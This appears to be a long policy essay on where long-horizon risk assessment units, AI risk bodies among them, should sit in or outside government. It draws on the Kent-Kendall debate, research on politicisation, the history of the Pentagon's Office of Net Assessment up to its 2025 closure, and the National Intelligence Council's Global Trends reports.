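# Where long-horizon AI risk assessment units should sit within or outside the state

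## What these units do and what their placement decides

A long-horizon assessment unit is a small group of analysts who study risks and trends beyond the current decision or budget cycle, usually five to thirty years ahead, for people who can act on them. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, is a well-known example. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to assess AI risks, but the field moves so fast that the useful horizon is often much shorter than five years.

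The founders of such a unit have to decide its placement, which covers where it sits in or outside government, whom it reports to, and who can close it. It is hard to find a placement that gives analysts both access to government and independence from it. Analysts who work closely with a president or minister see secret papers and have a powerful reader, but that reader can press them for a more convenient answer or shut the unit down. Analysts at a university can write what they like, but officials don't have to read it.

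### Long-horizon work and its neighbours

In Britain much of this work is called horizon scanning. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the Government Office for Science, uses a 2013 review's definition of the term as the systematic search for threats, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". The guide presents the future as a widening cone of possible outcomes, so its methods produce scenarios against which officials can test a policy, rather than the single prediction a forecaster would give. As a result, nobody can assess the work during the term of the minister who funded it, and a unit looking thirty years ahead cannot easily justify its budget by being proved right.

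Current intelligence, which reports the day's or week's events, competes with long-range assessment for the same readers and usually gets more of their attention. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1982 to 1986 and later the whole agency, wrote in *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* that senior officials read a great deal, but mostly about the issue in front of them. He had heard that the average assistant secretary stayed in post for 21 months, which made the habit understandable. He called the effort to get senior people into meetings on longer-range needs "an exercise in frustration".

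Model testers do a different job from assessors. They measure what an existing AI system can do, often with a benchmark, which is a standard set of problems. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Its partner was the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Regulators can compel, through licences, fines and bans, whereas assessors can only inform unless a law gives them more power.

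AI safety institutes mostly test present models and do only some long-horizon work. This is true of CAISSI, whose task is to assess the safety of new AI products, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A series of test results is useful for long-horizon work because it shows how quickly an ability is growing. Somebody still has to work out from those results what a government should expect in 2032, and a testing team has no particular reason to employ that person.

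### The range of placements

A unit's possible locations can be ordered roughly by their distance from the executive, the branch of government that a president or ministers lead.

| Where the unit sits | Who can close or starve it | Who reads it first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | The leader, at once | The leader and close advisers | A prime minister's strategy unit |
| Government department | The minister or secretary | The department's own officials | Office of Net Assessment; CAISSI; AISI |
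| Statutory body | The legislature, by changing the law | Ministers, who may have a duty to reply | Britain's Climate Change Committee |
| Legislature | Its members, through the budget | Committees and their staff | The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment |
| Contract research centre | The agencies that buy its studies | Those agencies | The RAND Corporation |
| Endowed or donor-funded institute | Donors and the host university | Other researchers | Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute |
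| Company-funded evaluator | The companies that pay it or let it in | The companies | Firms that test AI models under contract to the developers |
| Multi-government panel | Member governments, acting together | All of them, and none in particular | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |

A unit has a statutory footing when legislation fixes its existence, remit or budget line. This prevents a minister from abolishing the unit alone, but it does not oblige anyone to read the unit's work with an open mind.

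The ordering reflects only distance from ministers. A company-funded evaluator is far from the cabinet but very close to the firms whose models it examines. Formal reporting lines also do not always match working ones. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The dispute over distance

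Americans have argued about the right distance between intelligence analysts and policymakers since the CIA's first years. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime forerunner. In 1945 the branch's 1,500 staff moved to the State Department, which then split them among its regional bureaus, under the officials who ran policy there. The reorganisation went badly. Kent resigned in 1946, and the experience led to his *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), the classic statement on the question, as Jack Davis recounts in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*.

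Kent thought that good administration could cure most of the problems that arise when analysts work close to policymakers. Policy bosses might use analysts as extra hands, bury them in trivial questions, or let research standards slip, but a competent manager could deal with all of that. Kent saw no cure for slant, which creeps in when analysts facing hard questions wonder which answer the boss would like. Kent therefore did not want analysts to come "so close that [they lose their] objectivity". Yet Kent conceded that too much distance was the greater danger, because analysts who do not know what a decision-maker is trying to decide will produce work that nobody can use. Kent's remedy was to keep the two organisations separate while working constantly to make their people familiar with one another.

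Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the Latin American branch of the CIA's forerunner, reviewed the book that same year and considered the bargain irrelevant. His main criticism was that Kent and official Washington felt compelled to predict, treating events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that analysts had only to read out. Kendall wanted conditional statements about which factors would decide whether General de Gaulle came to power and how outsiders could influence them. Analysts would then have to consider American domestic politics and policies the government had not adopted, both of which were off limits by the custom of the time. They would also have to write for "politically responsible" leaders rather than for the planners beneath them, whom Kent's analysts would have served.

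For long-horizon work, Kendall has the better argument about what form the product should take. A flat prediction for 2050 gives a minister nothing to act on, while a list of the factors that will decide the outcome, marked to show which ones a government can change, gives the minister somewhere to start. But an analyst who spends the day working out which factors a leader could change is already close to recommending action, which is what Kent feared.

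Davis doubts that the two men ever argued the matter out, and Kent seems to have ignored the review. The CIA's later history is more instructive, because the agency's readers changed while its place on the organisation chart barely did. President Eisenhower decided policy in regular, prepared meetings, and the agency's formal estimates had a fixed place in the briefing books. For part of the 1950s, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, old law-school classmates, drove to work together. President Kennedy worked ad hoc, and the estimates often arrived a day late. The agency also moved its headquarters to suburban Virginia, and its analysts grew more inward-looking. Kent, by then running the estimates office, came to care more about independence than guidance, and warned that analysts who "go downtown" would end up serving power.

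In the 1980s Gates pushed the other way, toward closer contact with policymakers. Analysts had to be "down in the trenches" with them, and every assessment had to spell out its implications for American policy. The resistance came largely from analysts, some of whom invoked Kent's name. *Synthesizing with Clients*, an article the CIA published, notes that the fear of contamination seems to have come entirely from the analytical side, with no sign that early policymakers shared it. Gates acknowledged that closeness could do harm, since officials phrased their questions carefully, withheld information, widened or narrowed the issue, and on rare occasions tried to intimidate analysts. But he thought officials usually just ignored unwelcome findings, and he trusted professional pride and a second set of readers, in Congress, to handle the rest. The CIA sent Congress some 5,000 reports in 1986,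 and Gates argued that it made little sense to slant a report to please the White House when members of both parties would see it too.

Gates had an interest in that conclusion. Tomes (2015) notes in *On the Politicization of Intelligence* that accusations that he had slanted analysis of the Soviet threat later complicated his confirmation as CIA director.

One compromise is to lend analysts to a policy office. Davis favours the old practice of doing this for a year or two, and suggests loans as short as a day, provided that nobody presents their work there as an intelligence assessment.

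### When leaders press

Politicisation occurs when analysts bend an assessment to suit those in power, either under pressure or in anticipation of a bad reception. The political scientist Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, distinguishes a direct form, in which leaders reward pliant analysts and threaten stubborn ones, from an indirect form, in which leaders use hints. Tomes, drawing on a textbook by Mark Lowenthal, lists a type that occurs even without hints, in which an analyst who has had several bad receptions quietly writes the next report to avoid another. In an interview, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner explained that politicisation leads to false confidence because analysts present patchy evidence as if it were firm.

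An assessor is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of those it assesses or depends on. These may be companies, donors or parent organisations as well as officeholders. Rovner cites historians who found that US Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of Soviet missile strength than other agencies did, at a time when the service promoted analysts who produced high estimates, which justified more American missiles and bombers.

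Both Kent and Gates assumed that the risk of pressure depends on analysts' distance from policymakers. Rovner set out to test this by asking why leaders, who are free to ignore analysts, would go to the trouble and risk of forcing them to change their findings. Rovner concludes that leaders apply pressure when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and also face a domestic group strong enough to wreck the policy or their careers. They then need the analysts' visible support, because secret information is unusually persuasive.

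Vietnam offers the clearest comparison. In 1964, CIA estimates undercut the domino theory, the main public case for American involvement, and the Johnson White House barely objected. In 1967, the agency estimated that enemy forces were perhaps twice as large as the military said, and the White House made it accept the military's figure. The agency's formal position was the same in both years, but by 1967 Johnson had committed himself to the war and an opposition had formed. A rival explanation is that the CIA's director in 1967 was personally much closer to the president than the 1964 director had been, but Rovner finds that this fits the timing less well. Before the 2003 Iraq war, British and American leaders also pressed their agencies in very similar ways, although British intelligence is much closer to policy.

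This is good evidence that distance alone does not protect an agency from pressure, but weaker evidence that distance has no effect. Leaders applied pressure in five of Rovner's six cases, so the cases cannot show how often distance prevented a conflict from starting. All six also involve large intelligence services whose support was valuable to leaders because the services held secret information. A team writing scenarios for 2050 from public sources has little of that authority, so leaders are more likely to ignore it than to pressure it. A government centre that holds unpublished results on unreleased AI models looks more like Rovner's agencies.

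Rovner and Gates disagree about how readers in Congress affect intelligence estimates. Gates considered them a guarantee of honesty. In Rovner's account of 1969, opposition in Congress to a missile defence system drove the Nixon administration to put pressure on the CIA over its estimate of a Soviet missile, once the press had revealed that the administration and the agency disagreed. Rovner would keep estimates secret for that reason, though he admits that voters could not then judge the policy based on them. Both men may be right, at different times. Outside readers make a slanted report easier to catch, but they also give a leader who is already in a public fight a stronger motive to demand one.

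### Three variables and four tests

Placement is one of three variables that affect what a unit can say and whether anyone acts on it. Another is career incentives, meaning what staff gain or lose in promotion, pay and future jobs by reaching a given conclusion. CIA analysts used to be unusually safe because the agency answers to no policy department, so they could contradict the Pentagon or the State Department without damaging their careers. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*, judges that this protection seems to have gone after the Director of National Intelligence fired managers of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's joint estimates. The firings followed an assessment that undercut the administration's legal case for deporting Venezuelan migrants.

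The remaining variable is the consumer relationship. A consumer is the person or body an assessment is written for, who could act on it. The relationship depends on whether the consumer asked for the work, reads it and has a decision to make. Eisenhower and Kennedy, for example, used the same CIA quite differently. The consumer may also be the sponsor, who pays for the unit or protects it.

Four tests can be used to compare units as different as a Pentagon office and a university institute: access, candour, use and survival. Access is whether staff can see the secret papers, company data or unreleased models that their question requires. Candour is whether they can put an unwelcome conclusion in writing and send it to the person it concerns. Use is whether a decision-maker acted differently because of the work. This is the hardest to establish, since officials seldom record what changed their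 minds. Survival is whether the unit continues after a change of leader, a budget cut or delivering bad news. Survival counts for little without candour, because a unit can survive by never delivering bad news.

A hypothetical case shows how a unit's access, candour, survival and influence can conflict. A science ministry sets up a team to judge how far the country's electricity grid will depend on AI by 2036. Inside the ministry, the team can read confidential incident reports and the test results that AI companies share with the government. In its second year, it concludes that the minister's own modernisation programme will leave engineers unable to run the grid by hand. The minister's office asks the team to soften this finding. The director refuses and moves the team to a university on a ten-year grant. The team publishes the finding unchanged, and no minister can now close the team,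 but it loses access to the incident reports and test results. Its next study relies on published material, and the ministry's engineers stop reading when they notice that the study is two years out of date. Parliament could restore the team's access by giving it a legal right to the data, but that alone would not get the engineers to read its reports again.

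## The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

For half a century the Office of Net Assessment gave the US secretary of defense comparisons of American and rival military power, usually looking 20 to 30 years ahead. It had about a dozen staff and cost roughly $10 million to $20 million a year. Andrew Marshall founded the office in 1973 and ran it until 2015. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed it in March 2025 and restored a smaller version later that year.

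### Why the Pentagon wanted it

Around 1970, nobody in Washington had the job of comparing American and Soviet military power as a whole. The CIA studied Soviet forces but by custom did not study American ones. The armed services knew their own forces but had budgets to defend. President Nixon's National Security Council set up a small group to make the comparison, and Marshall, who had spent two decades at RAND, came to lead it. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) recounts that in 1973 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed to create a Pentagon office for this work. Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote the essay, once worked in the office, and much of what the public knows about its history comes from former staff like him.

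The office sent its findings directly to the department's senior leaders so that officials in between could not block or weaken them. Marshall told the staff that they were there "to inform, not to please". The political scientist Eliot Cohen recalled that some of the office's products went to only one or two people, according to *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

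The secretary of defense was both the office's sponsor and its main customer. Twelve people held that post during Andrew Marshall's 41 years as director, and the office's influence often depended on each one's priorities and relationship with him. Donald Rumsfeld relied on Marshall heavily in the early 2000s. A secretary with other interests could leave the reports unread, and the office had no other customer of the same rank.

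### How the office made an assessment

Marshall described the method in 1972, while still on the National Security Council staff. A net assessment would diagnose where each side was efficient or wasteful and where it held an advantage, but it would not recommend how many ships or divisions to buy. This was close to what Willmoore Kendall had wanted from the CIA, and leaving out recommendations partly addressed Sherman Kent's worry about advocacy.

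An analyst, often a military officer on a posting of a few years, took one area of competition, such as the balance of forces in central Europe or at sea. The work usually had four parts:

1. A judgement of how the two sides stood, and how that had changed over a decade or more.
2. The asymmetries, meaning differences in aims, geography, training or organisation that a simple count of weapons would hide.
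3. The uncertainties that could overturn the judgement.
4. The problems and opportunities that followed for the secretary.

A count of tanks in Germany, for example, might show a large Soviet lead. The analyst would then ask whether Soviet units could keep their tanks supplied after the first week, how much freedom their junior officers had, and how Soviet planners themselves assessed the balance. Marshall cared a great deal about the Soviet assessment because Soviet leaders would use it to decide whether to risk a war, even if it looked odd to American officials.

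Yang Zi, writing for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, says the office drew on history, economics and the study of culture, and looked for discontinuities, points where a rival might suddenly change course. The office also ran thousands of war games over the decades, often with the armed services or think tanks.

### What the Soviet military cost

The office's longest dispute was with the CIA, over the share of Soviet output that went to defence. In the early 1970s the agency put it at 6 to 8 per cent of gross national product, close to the American share. Marshall and Schlesinger found this hard to believe. The CIA itself estimated that the Soviet economy was little more than half the size of America's, yet it supported forces that were larger in many categories. The CIA's figure could be right only if Soviet arms factories were remarkably efficient, unlike most of the Soviet economy.

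CIA analysts estimated Soviet military spending by listing the tanks, ships, missiles and soldiers, working out what each would cost, and converting the total into roubles. In 1976, using new evidence about Soviet prices, they roughly doubled their estimate in roubles and raised its estimated share of GNP to between 11 and 13 per cent. Their count of the forces had not changed, but they had overestimated the efficiency of the factories that supplied them.

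Marshall considered even the new figure too low. The CIA's count left out some of the cost of preparing for war and of supporting allied states, and the office paid RAND researchers to estimate what the Soviet empire cost Moscow. Marshall also suspected that the economy was smaller than the CIA believed, as émigré economists such as Igor Birman were arguing. If analysts put military spending at 15 units and national output at 100, the burden is 15 per cent. If they have missed 4 units of spending and output is really 65, the burden is 19 out of 65, or 29 per cent. The real estimates differed in roughly this way. By the late 1980s the CIA put the burden at 15 to 17 per cent, while Marshall thought it was between 20 and 30 per cent, or higher.

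The number mattered because it changed which American strategy made sense. A country can spend 7 per cent of its output on arms for decades, but spending close to 30 per cent wears it out, and a rival can speed this up by choosing weapons that are expensive to counter. For example, Soviet leaders had thousands of miles of border to defend and remembered the German invasion of 1941, so each new American bomber pushed them to spend more on air defences, which did not threaten the United States. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger adopted this approach for the whole department under the name "competitive strategies".

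It is unclear how much of this was the office's doing. We can be fairly sure that it kept the question open for some fifteen years, paid for outside research, and gave successive secretaries a reason to distrust the CIA's estimate. But CIA analysts made the 1976 revision themselves, using new intelligence. The Reagan administration also had plenty of other reasons to build weapons, and many of its supporters drew the opposite lesson from a high Soviet burden, that Moscow was preparing to fight.

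The end of the Cold War didn't settle the argument either. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev put the figure at 18 per cent of national income, nearer to the CIA's late estimate than to Marshall's, while other Soviet officials spoke of a quarter or more. Soviet prices were so artificial that an exact share may not exist. Marshall was right that the early estimate was far too low, but the evidence for the higher end of his own range is weaker.

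### The 1992 assessment

In the 1980s Soviet officers, especially Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, wrote that sensors, computers and accurate long-range missiles could be as destructive to an army as small nuclear weapons once a military linked them. Marshall's staff studied these writings. The 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces defeated a large Iraqi army in weeks, seemed to confirm the Soviet view. Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel in the office, to judge whether warfare was changing and what it would take to benefit from the change. Krepinevich finished *The Military-Technical Revolution: A Preliminary Assessment* in July 1992.

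Krepinevich mainly compared the situation in 1992 with the years between the world wars. Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, aircraft and radios in the 1930s, but the Germans built units and tactics that combined them, and in 1940 they beat a French army that was about as well equipped. A military revolution therefore required armed forces to develop new ways of fighting and reorganise around them, as well as adopt new technology, and those changes usually took decades. On this view the United States was at an early stage of such a revolution, with a lead that others could close. A future enemy with accurate missiles could strike the ports and airfields that American forces have to pass through to reach a distant war.

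This account of where weapons were heading has held up well. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the Gulf War, but about two-thirds of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. China has since built many missiles that can reach American bases in the western Pacific. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, which CNAS excerpted, Krepinevich also credits the office with focusing on China's ambitions in the 1990s, when few others in Washington saw the country as a future threat.

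The effect on the American military is harder to measure. The phrase "revolution in military affairs", which Marshall preferred to the assessment's title, spread through staff colleges and official plans during the 1990s. Krepinevich sat on a panel that reviewed defence policy in 1997. In 2001 Rumsfeld asked Marshall to lead a strategy review. According to the report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Rumsfeld then relied on him for ways to win quickly using speed, precision weapons and better surveillance.

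But the Air Force had its own reasons to want cheap guided bombs after the Gulf War and would probably have bought them anyway. The services also kept buying carriers, tanks and short-range fighters, whose future the assessment had put in doubt. The invasion of Iraq went roughly as the theory implied, but American troops then spent years fighting an insurgency in which long-range precision mattered much less.

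More recently the office championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for a war with China. Stealth bombers and submarines would first knock out China's long-range radar, and a larger naval assault would follow. Here too the office changed what planners argued about, but it is hard to name a weapon the United States bought or cancelled because of it.

### Careers and contracts

Marshall was a career official, so the post did not change hands when administrations did. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), published by the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of War, lists only two permanent directors, Marshall until January 2015 and James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, from May 2015 to March 2025. Marshall stayed for four decades and wasn't seeking another job. He could work for years on a question nobody had asked, and if the current secretary wasn't interested, he could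 wait for a new one.

The military officers on the staff were in a weaker position because they returned after a few years to their own services, which controlled their promotion. A naval officer who concluded that aircraft carriers were becoming too vulnerable would soon be working for admirals who had commanded carriers. In Joshua Rovner's account, officers in US Air Force intelligence had a similar reason to overestimate Soviet missiles. Marshall's staff had some protection because the office's papers bypassed the services, which may never have seen some of them. No study seems to have traced these officers' later careers, so the strength of that protection is a guess.

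Most of the research money went to outside contractors, including think tanks, universities and individual scholars. This let a tiny office consult a historian of China one month and an economist the next. The contractors had little to fear from the Navy or the Air Force, but they had a strong reason to please Marshall and hold his interest, because as director he decided whether to hire them again.

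Former staff and contractors became the office's best protection. James Roche, who had worked for Marshall in the 1970s, was Air Force secretary under George W. Bush. Krepinevich ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that did contract work for the office, and Thomas Mahnken, another former staff member, later took it over. Such people could reach a secretary or a senator by telephone, and they had read classified work that outsiders could not. Their praise for the office is not fully reliable, however, because they owed part of their careers to it and readers cannot check the papers they admire.

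### The attempts to move it

In 1997, William Cohen, President Clinton's last defense secretary, proposed moving the office from the Pentagon to the National Defense University, the military's college for senior officers across the Potomac, as part of a plan to shrink headquarters staff. The office would have kept its name and much of its work but lost its place beside the secretary. Marshall's former staff and friends protested in Congress and the press, and Cohen dropped the proposal.

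In 2013 Chuck Hagel was also looking for savings, and the office's supporters began organising before any decision was public. Intelligence Community News' *Bill to require independent Office of Net Assessment in Pentagon introduced* reported that six former defense secretaries, including Harold Brown and Robert Gates, wrote to Hagel that October asking him to preserve the office. Gates signed even though in the 1980s Marshall had disputed his CIA analysts' figures on the Soviet Union.

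Hagel kept the office but announced that it would report to the under secretary for policy. Randy Forbes, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on sea power, called this a "truly foolish decision" that would expose the office to political pressure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senior HASC Official Pushes Back on Office of Net Assessment Moves*. The objection has some force, because the under secretary helps write the strategies whose weaknesses a net assessment might expose, and would have been able to edit the office's criticism of them.

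In January 2014 two Republicans and two Democrats introduced legislation to guarantee the office a direct line to the secretary and a separate budget. A Senate bill that year would also have barred the secretary from delegating supervision of the office. The provision Congress passed that December, in the annual defence law, was much shorter. It required the secretary to "establish and maintain an independent organization" for net assessment, whose head would report directly to the secretary and could send views upward without anyone's approval. It did not include the separate budget, set no minimum staff or number of assessments, and specified no consequence if a secretary ignored it.

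Marshall retired a few weeks later, and Hagel's successor, Ashton Carter, chose Baker to replace him. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, the appointment reflected Carter's wish for assessments of near-term threats as well as distant ones. So the law fixed whom the office reported to, but the secretary could still shift its focus toward nearer-term threats by choosing who ran it.

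### The case against the office

Secrecy is the most basic problem. Defenders remember the assessments that proved accurate, such as the early work on China, but the office produced so many studies over fifty years that some were bound to look prescient, whatever the quality of the rest. To judge its record, an outsider would need a dated list of its main conclusions, including the mistaken ones, and no such list is public. The classification may be justified, since a paper on an enemy's weaknesses loses value when the enemy reads it, but it leaves Congress and taxpayers to take the office's worth on trust.

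Other critics complained that the office neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of threats that might never arrive. This is a weak criticism of a long-horizon unit, because thousands of other people in the Pentagon were already working on those wars.

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, spent years pressing the more damaging complaint that the office had stopped doing its job. In a letter to Hegseth in February 2025, Grassley asked about the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and about a decade of contracts. Some of the evidence came from Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office. He wrote to Baker in September 2016 that colleagues had called contractors' studies "derivative" and "college-level", and that one contractor had copied material from a World Bank report, according to Fox News (2025). Lovinger also complained that the office seemed to be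 buying overpriced academic papers instead of writing the classified assessments it existed to produce.

The best-known contracts went to Stefan Halper, an academic and FBI informant in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, who recorded conversations with Trump campaign officials. Between 2012 and 2016 the office paid him about $1 million for four studies of relations between the United States, Russia, China and India. The Pentagon's inspector general found that he had not properly documented the research. The office's staff could produce no evidence that he had visited the places, set up the advisory group or met the people named in his plan of work. For a study of China in 2030, he had proposed travelling to London and Tokyo. The contract set a fixed price on delivery, so it did not require travel receipts.

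Grassley suggested that Halper might have used the money to seek connections with the Trump campaign, and accused the office of stonewalling inquiries. The inspector general's findings, as Fox News reported them, concern missing paperwork and do not establish that the office had any part in the FBI's investigation, but they still reflect badly on the office. A dozen people were awarding as much as $20 million a year in research money, more than $1.5 million for each of them to supervise, while also doing their own analysis. An office stretched that thin can easily end up paying for reports that nobody has examined closely. The first of Halper's contracts dates from Marshall's time, so the weakness predated Baker.

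The office's defenders have mainly defended its purpose. Mahnken argued in March 2025 that the period looked "a lot like the Cold War", and that the Pentagon was giving up an office that had helped its leaders through the last one. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the closure "shortsighted". The office also took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to try and that often produces nothing useful at first. All of this may be true, and it is a good argument for having such an office, but it doesn't explain the missing documents or show how many net assessments the office wrote after 2007.

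### The closure of 2025

The Independent reported that Grassley recommended in person to Hegseth in January 2025 that he shut the office. Hegseth did so on 13 March. His order moved civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs, returned military officers to their services and ended the research contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in a form "consistent with" Hegseth's priorities. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department remained committed to forward-looking assessment. Grassley said "Praise the Lord" and put the saving at more than $20 million a year, about 0.002 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

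Cost alone therefore doesn't explain much. Yang Zi notes that Trump's supporters had long described the office as hostile to the president, and that the day after the order a Pentagon account on X accused it of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". This points to a partly political motive. But Hegseth was also making cuts in many other places, and Grassley's complaints about contracts had substance. Later the same year the administration closed the intelligence team that wrote the Global Trends reports, so long-range work was losing protection elsewhere too.

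Unless Congress had since repealed the 2014 section, Hegseth closed an office that the law required the secretary to maintain. The Historical Office records that he did it "by administrative action", and cites no act of Congress. The promise to rebuild the office may have given him a legal defence, since he could claim to be reorganising it. The statute did not keep the staff together for even a day after the order, and the contracts ended at the same time.

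The Washington Post reported on 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, and its budget is smaller than before. Yet the Historical Office's July 2026 list places the director's post among former and disestablished positions, ends Baker's term on the day of the order and names no successor. The entry was still there in August. Both accounts can be correct, because the list covers senior posts. The old director was a principal adviser to the secretary and deputy secretary, and a lower-ranking head would not necessarily appear. Most likely, the office exists again but without the post that gave it direct access to the secretary.

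### Access, candour, use and survival

The old office had very good access to information. Its staff could see classified intelligence on rivals and, unlike the CIA, could compare it with secret information about American forces. Contractors also gave it outside expertise.

The office's candour is harder to judge, although its structure encouraged it. The director had long tenure, answered to no policy official and wrote for a secretary whose career did not usually depend on the conclusions. Secretaries also had little reason to tamper with a secret paper on the balance of power in 2030, because they could hardly use it to defend a policy in public, which was the usual motive for pressure in Rovner's cases. The CIA dispute shows that the office would contradict a powerful agency for years. There is less evidence on whether it would tell a secretary that the secretary's favourite programme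 was a mistake, because those papers, if they exist, are the least likely to become public.

The Pentagon used the office's work in bursts, under Defense Secretaries Schlesinger, Weinberger and Rumsfeld. The office had the most effect when a secretary already wanted to challenge the department and Marshall could supply the argument. Former staff also spread its ideas without written reports when they moved into senior posts, such as Air Force secretary. That influence may well be larger than any recorded in the files, but nobody can measure it.

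The office lasted 51 years even though it depended on one reader, the secretary of defense. It survived the attempts of 1997 and 2013 because respected former officials vouched for it and the secretaries cared what they thought. In 2025 similar figures made a similar appeal, but the secretary had little reason to value their opinion. The secrecy that had protected the office's work also weakened its defense, because its supporters could not publish the assessments that would have answered Grassley.

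## The US National Intelligence Council and its Global Trends reports

The National Intelligence Council is a group of senior analysts who write the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments for the president and other top officials. Between 1997 and 2021 it also published seven editions of Global Trends, a report on how the world might look fifteen to twenty years later. Unlike the Office of Net Assessment's papers, Global Trends was public. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, abolished the team that produced it and suppressed the edition the team had drafted.

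### From the CIA to the Director of National Intelligence

President Truman wanted strategic intelligence to come from people who did not run policy, so in 1950 the government set up a Board of National Estimates outside the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Treverton and Hutchings, who have both chaired the council, call this a wise judgement in *An invisible government agency produces crucial national security intelligence*. They share Sherman Kent's fear that closeness to policymakers leads to slanted analysis.

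The board, which Kent ran for many years, eventually became too detached. William Colby, who became head of the CIA in 1973, sensed an "ivory-tower mentality" there, as Treverton recounts in *Seeking for Strategy* (2018). Colby replaced it with twelve senior assistants called national intelligence officers, who each covered a region or subject and reported directly to him. In 1979 these officers became the National Intelligence Council.

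Congress gave the council a statutory basis in 1992 and kept it in the 2004 law that created a director of national intelligence to coordinate all the agencies. That law followed the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The council then reported to the new director instead of the CIA's, but its staff stayed on the seventh floor of CIA headquarters, a few miles from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The council also lost rank. It had been one of only two bodies that helped the CIA's head oversee the other agencies, and it became one of four organisations under a deputy director. By 2017 it had 17 national intelligence officers and about 150 staff.

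### How the council made a report

The first Global Trends report appeared in 1997 under Richard Cooper, a Harvard professor who chaired the council. The council later set up a small unit to keep the long-range work going. This unit became the Strategic Futures Group, which did most of the work on each report.

The staff relied far more on conversations than on classified information. Kojm (2015), in *Change and Continuity*, his account of five years as chairman, points out that no classified source can describe the world fifteen years from now. For the January 2017 edition, the staff talked to more than 2,500 people in more than 35 countries, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. They included students in Mexico City and entrepreneurs in Bangalore. That edition took two years. The Nation's *Delusions of the US Intelligence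 Apparatus*, a hostile account, adds that teams of experts played foreign governments in simulations.

The introduction to the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* explains how the staff built the argument in three layers:

1. Structural forces, meaning population, environment, economics and technology, which the staff could project with reasonable confidence.
2. The ways in which people, states and the international system might respond to those forces, which are less certain because they depend on human choices.
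3. The main remaining uncertainties, which the staff combined into five scenarios for 2040.

The scenarios differ in how severe the world's shared problems become, how countries and other groups deal with one another, and what governments prioritize. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", the problems are severe and governments cooperate only after an environmental catastrophe, when China and the European Union lead a worldwide response. In "Competitive Coexistence", which assumes milder conditions, the United States and China remain rivals but keep trading.

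The council timed the report for a new presidential term. The 2000 edition is dated 13 December, a few weeks before George W. Bush took office. The 2017 edition came out eleven days before Donald Trump's inauguration, and the 2021 edition came out in March, after Joe Biden's. The council presented the 2021 edition as its own view rather than the agreed position of the intelligence agencies, so no agency had to endorse it.

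### Forecasts and outcomes

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) is the easiest edition to check because it contains many numbers and its target year has passed.

| Subject | Forecast for 2015 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.2 billion | About 7.4 billion |
| India's population | More than 1.2 billion | About 1.3 billion |
| Russia's population | Possibly as low as 130 to 135 million | About 144 million, without Crimea |
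| South Africa's population | 38.7 million | About 55 million |

The projection for South Africa was badly wrong. The council expected AIDS to shrink the country's population by almost 5 million, but the population grew. Cheaper drugs, which foreign governments helped to buy, explain part of the error. The council's chairman had told an audience that he wanted governments to act on the report and "cause many of our projections to turn out wrong" (Gannon, 2001). Such forecasts are harder to score because people may heed the warning and prevent the predicted outcome.

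The political forecasts had mixed results. David Gordon, one of the main authors, was proudest of the treatment of China as a coming power, which he said was not the common view in 2000. Pavgi (2014), in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, found that the passages on China's missiles and its ambitions in the South China Sea had held up well. The council expected Russia to remain "internally weak", with its permanent seat on the UN Security Council as its main link to the international system. Russia's economy was in trouble by late 2014, but the country had annexed Crimea earlier that year. The council also wrote that Iraq "could also develop a nuclear weapon" by 2015. American troops invaded in 2003 and found no active programme, but this did not make the forecast false, because "could" allows for either result.

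Forecasting economic shocks was a repeated weakness of the reports. The council admitted in 2000 that its first edition had not foreseen the Asian financial crisis, which began the year that edition was published. The 2000 edition predicted that world growth would return to the high rates of the 1960s, though it listed a long American downturn, which came in 2008, among the things that might prevent this. Treverton chaired the council in 2015, the year the 2000 edition had looked ahead to. He wrote in his essay *Global Trends* (2021) that it had done "pretty well" but had projected too many trends in a straight line.

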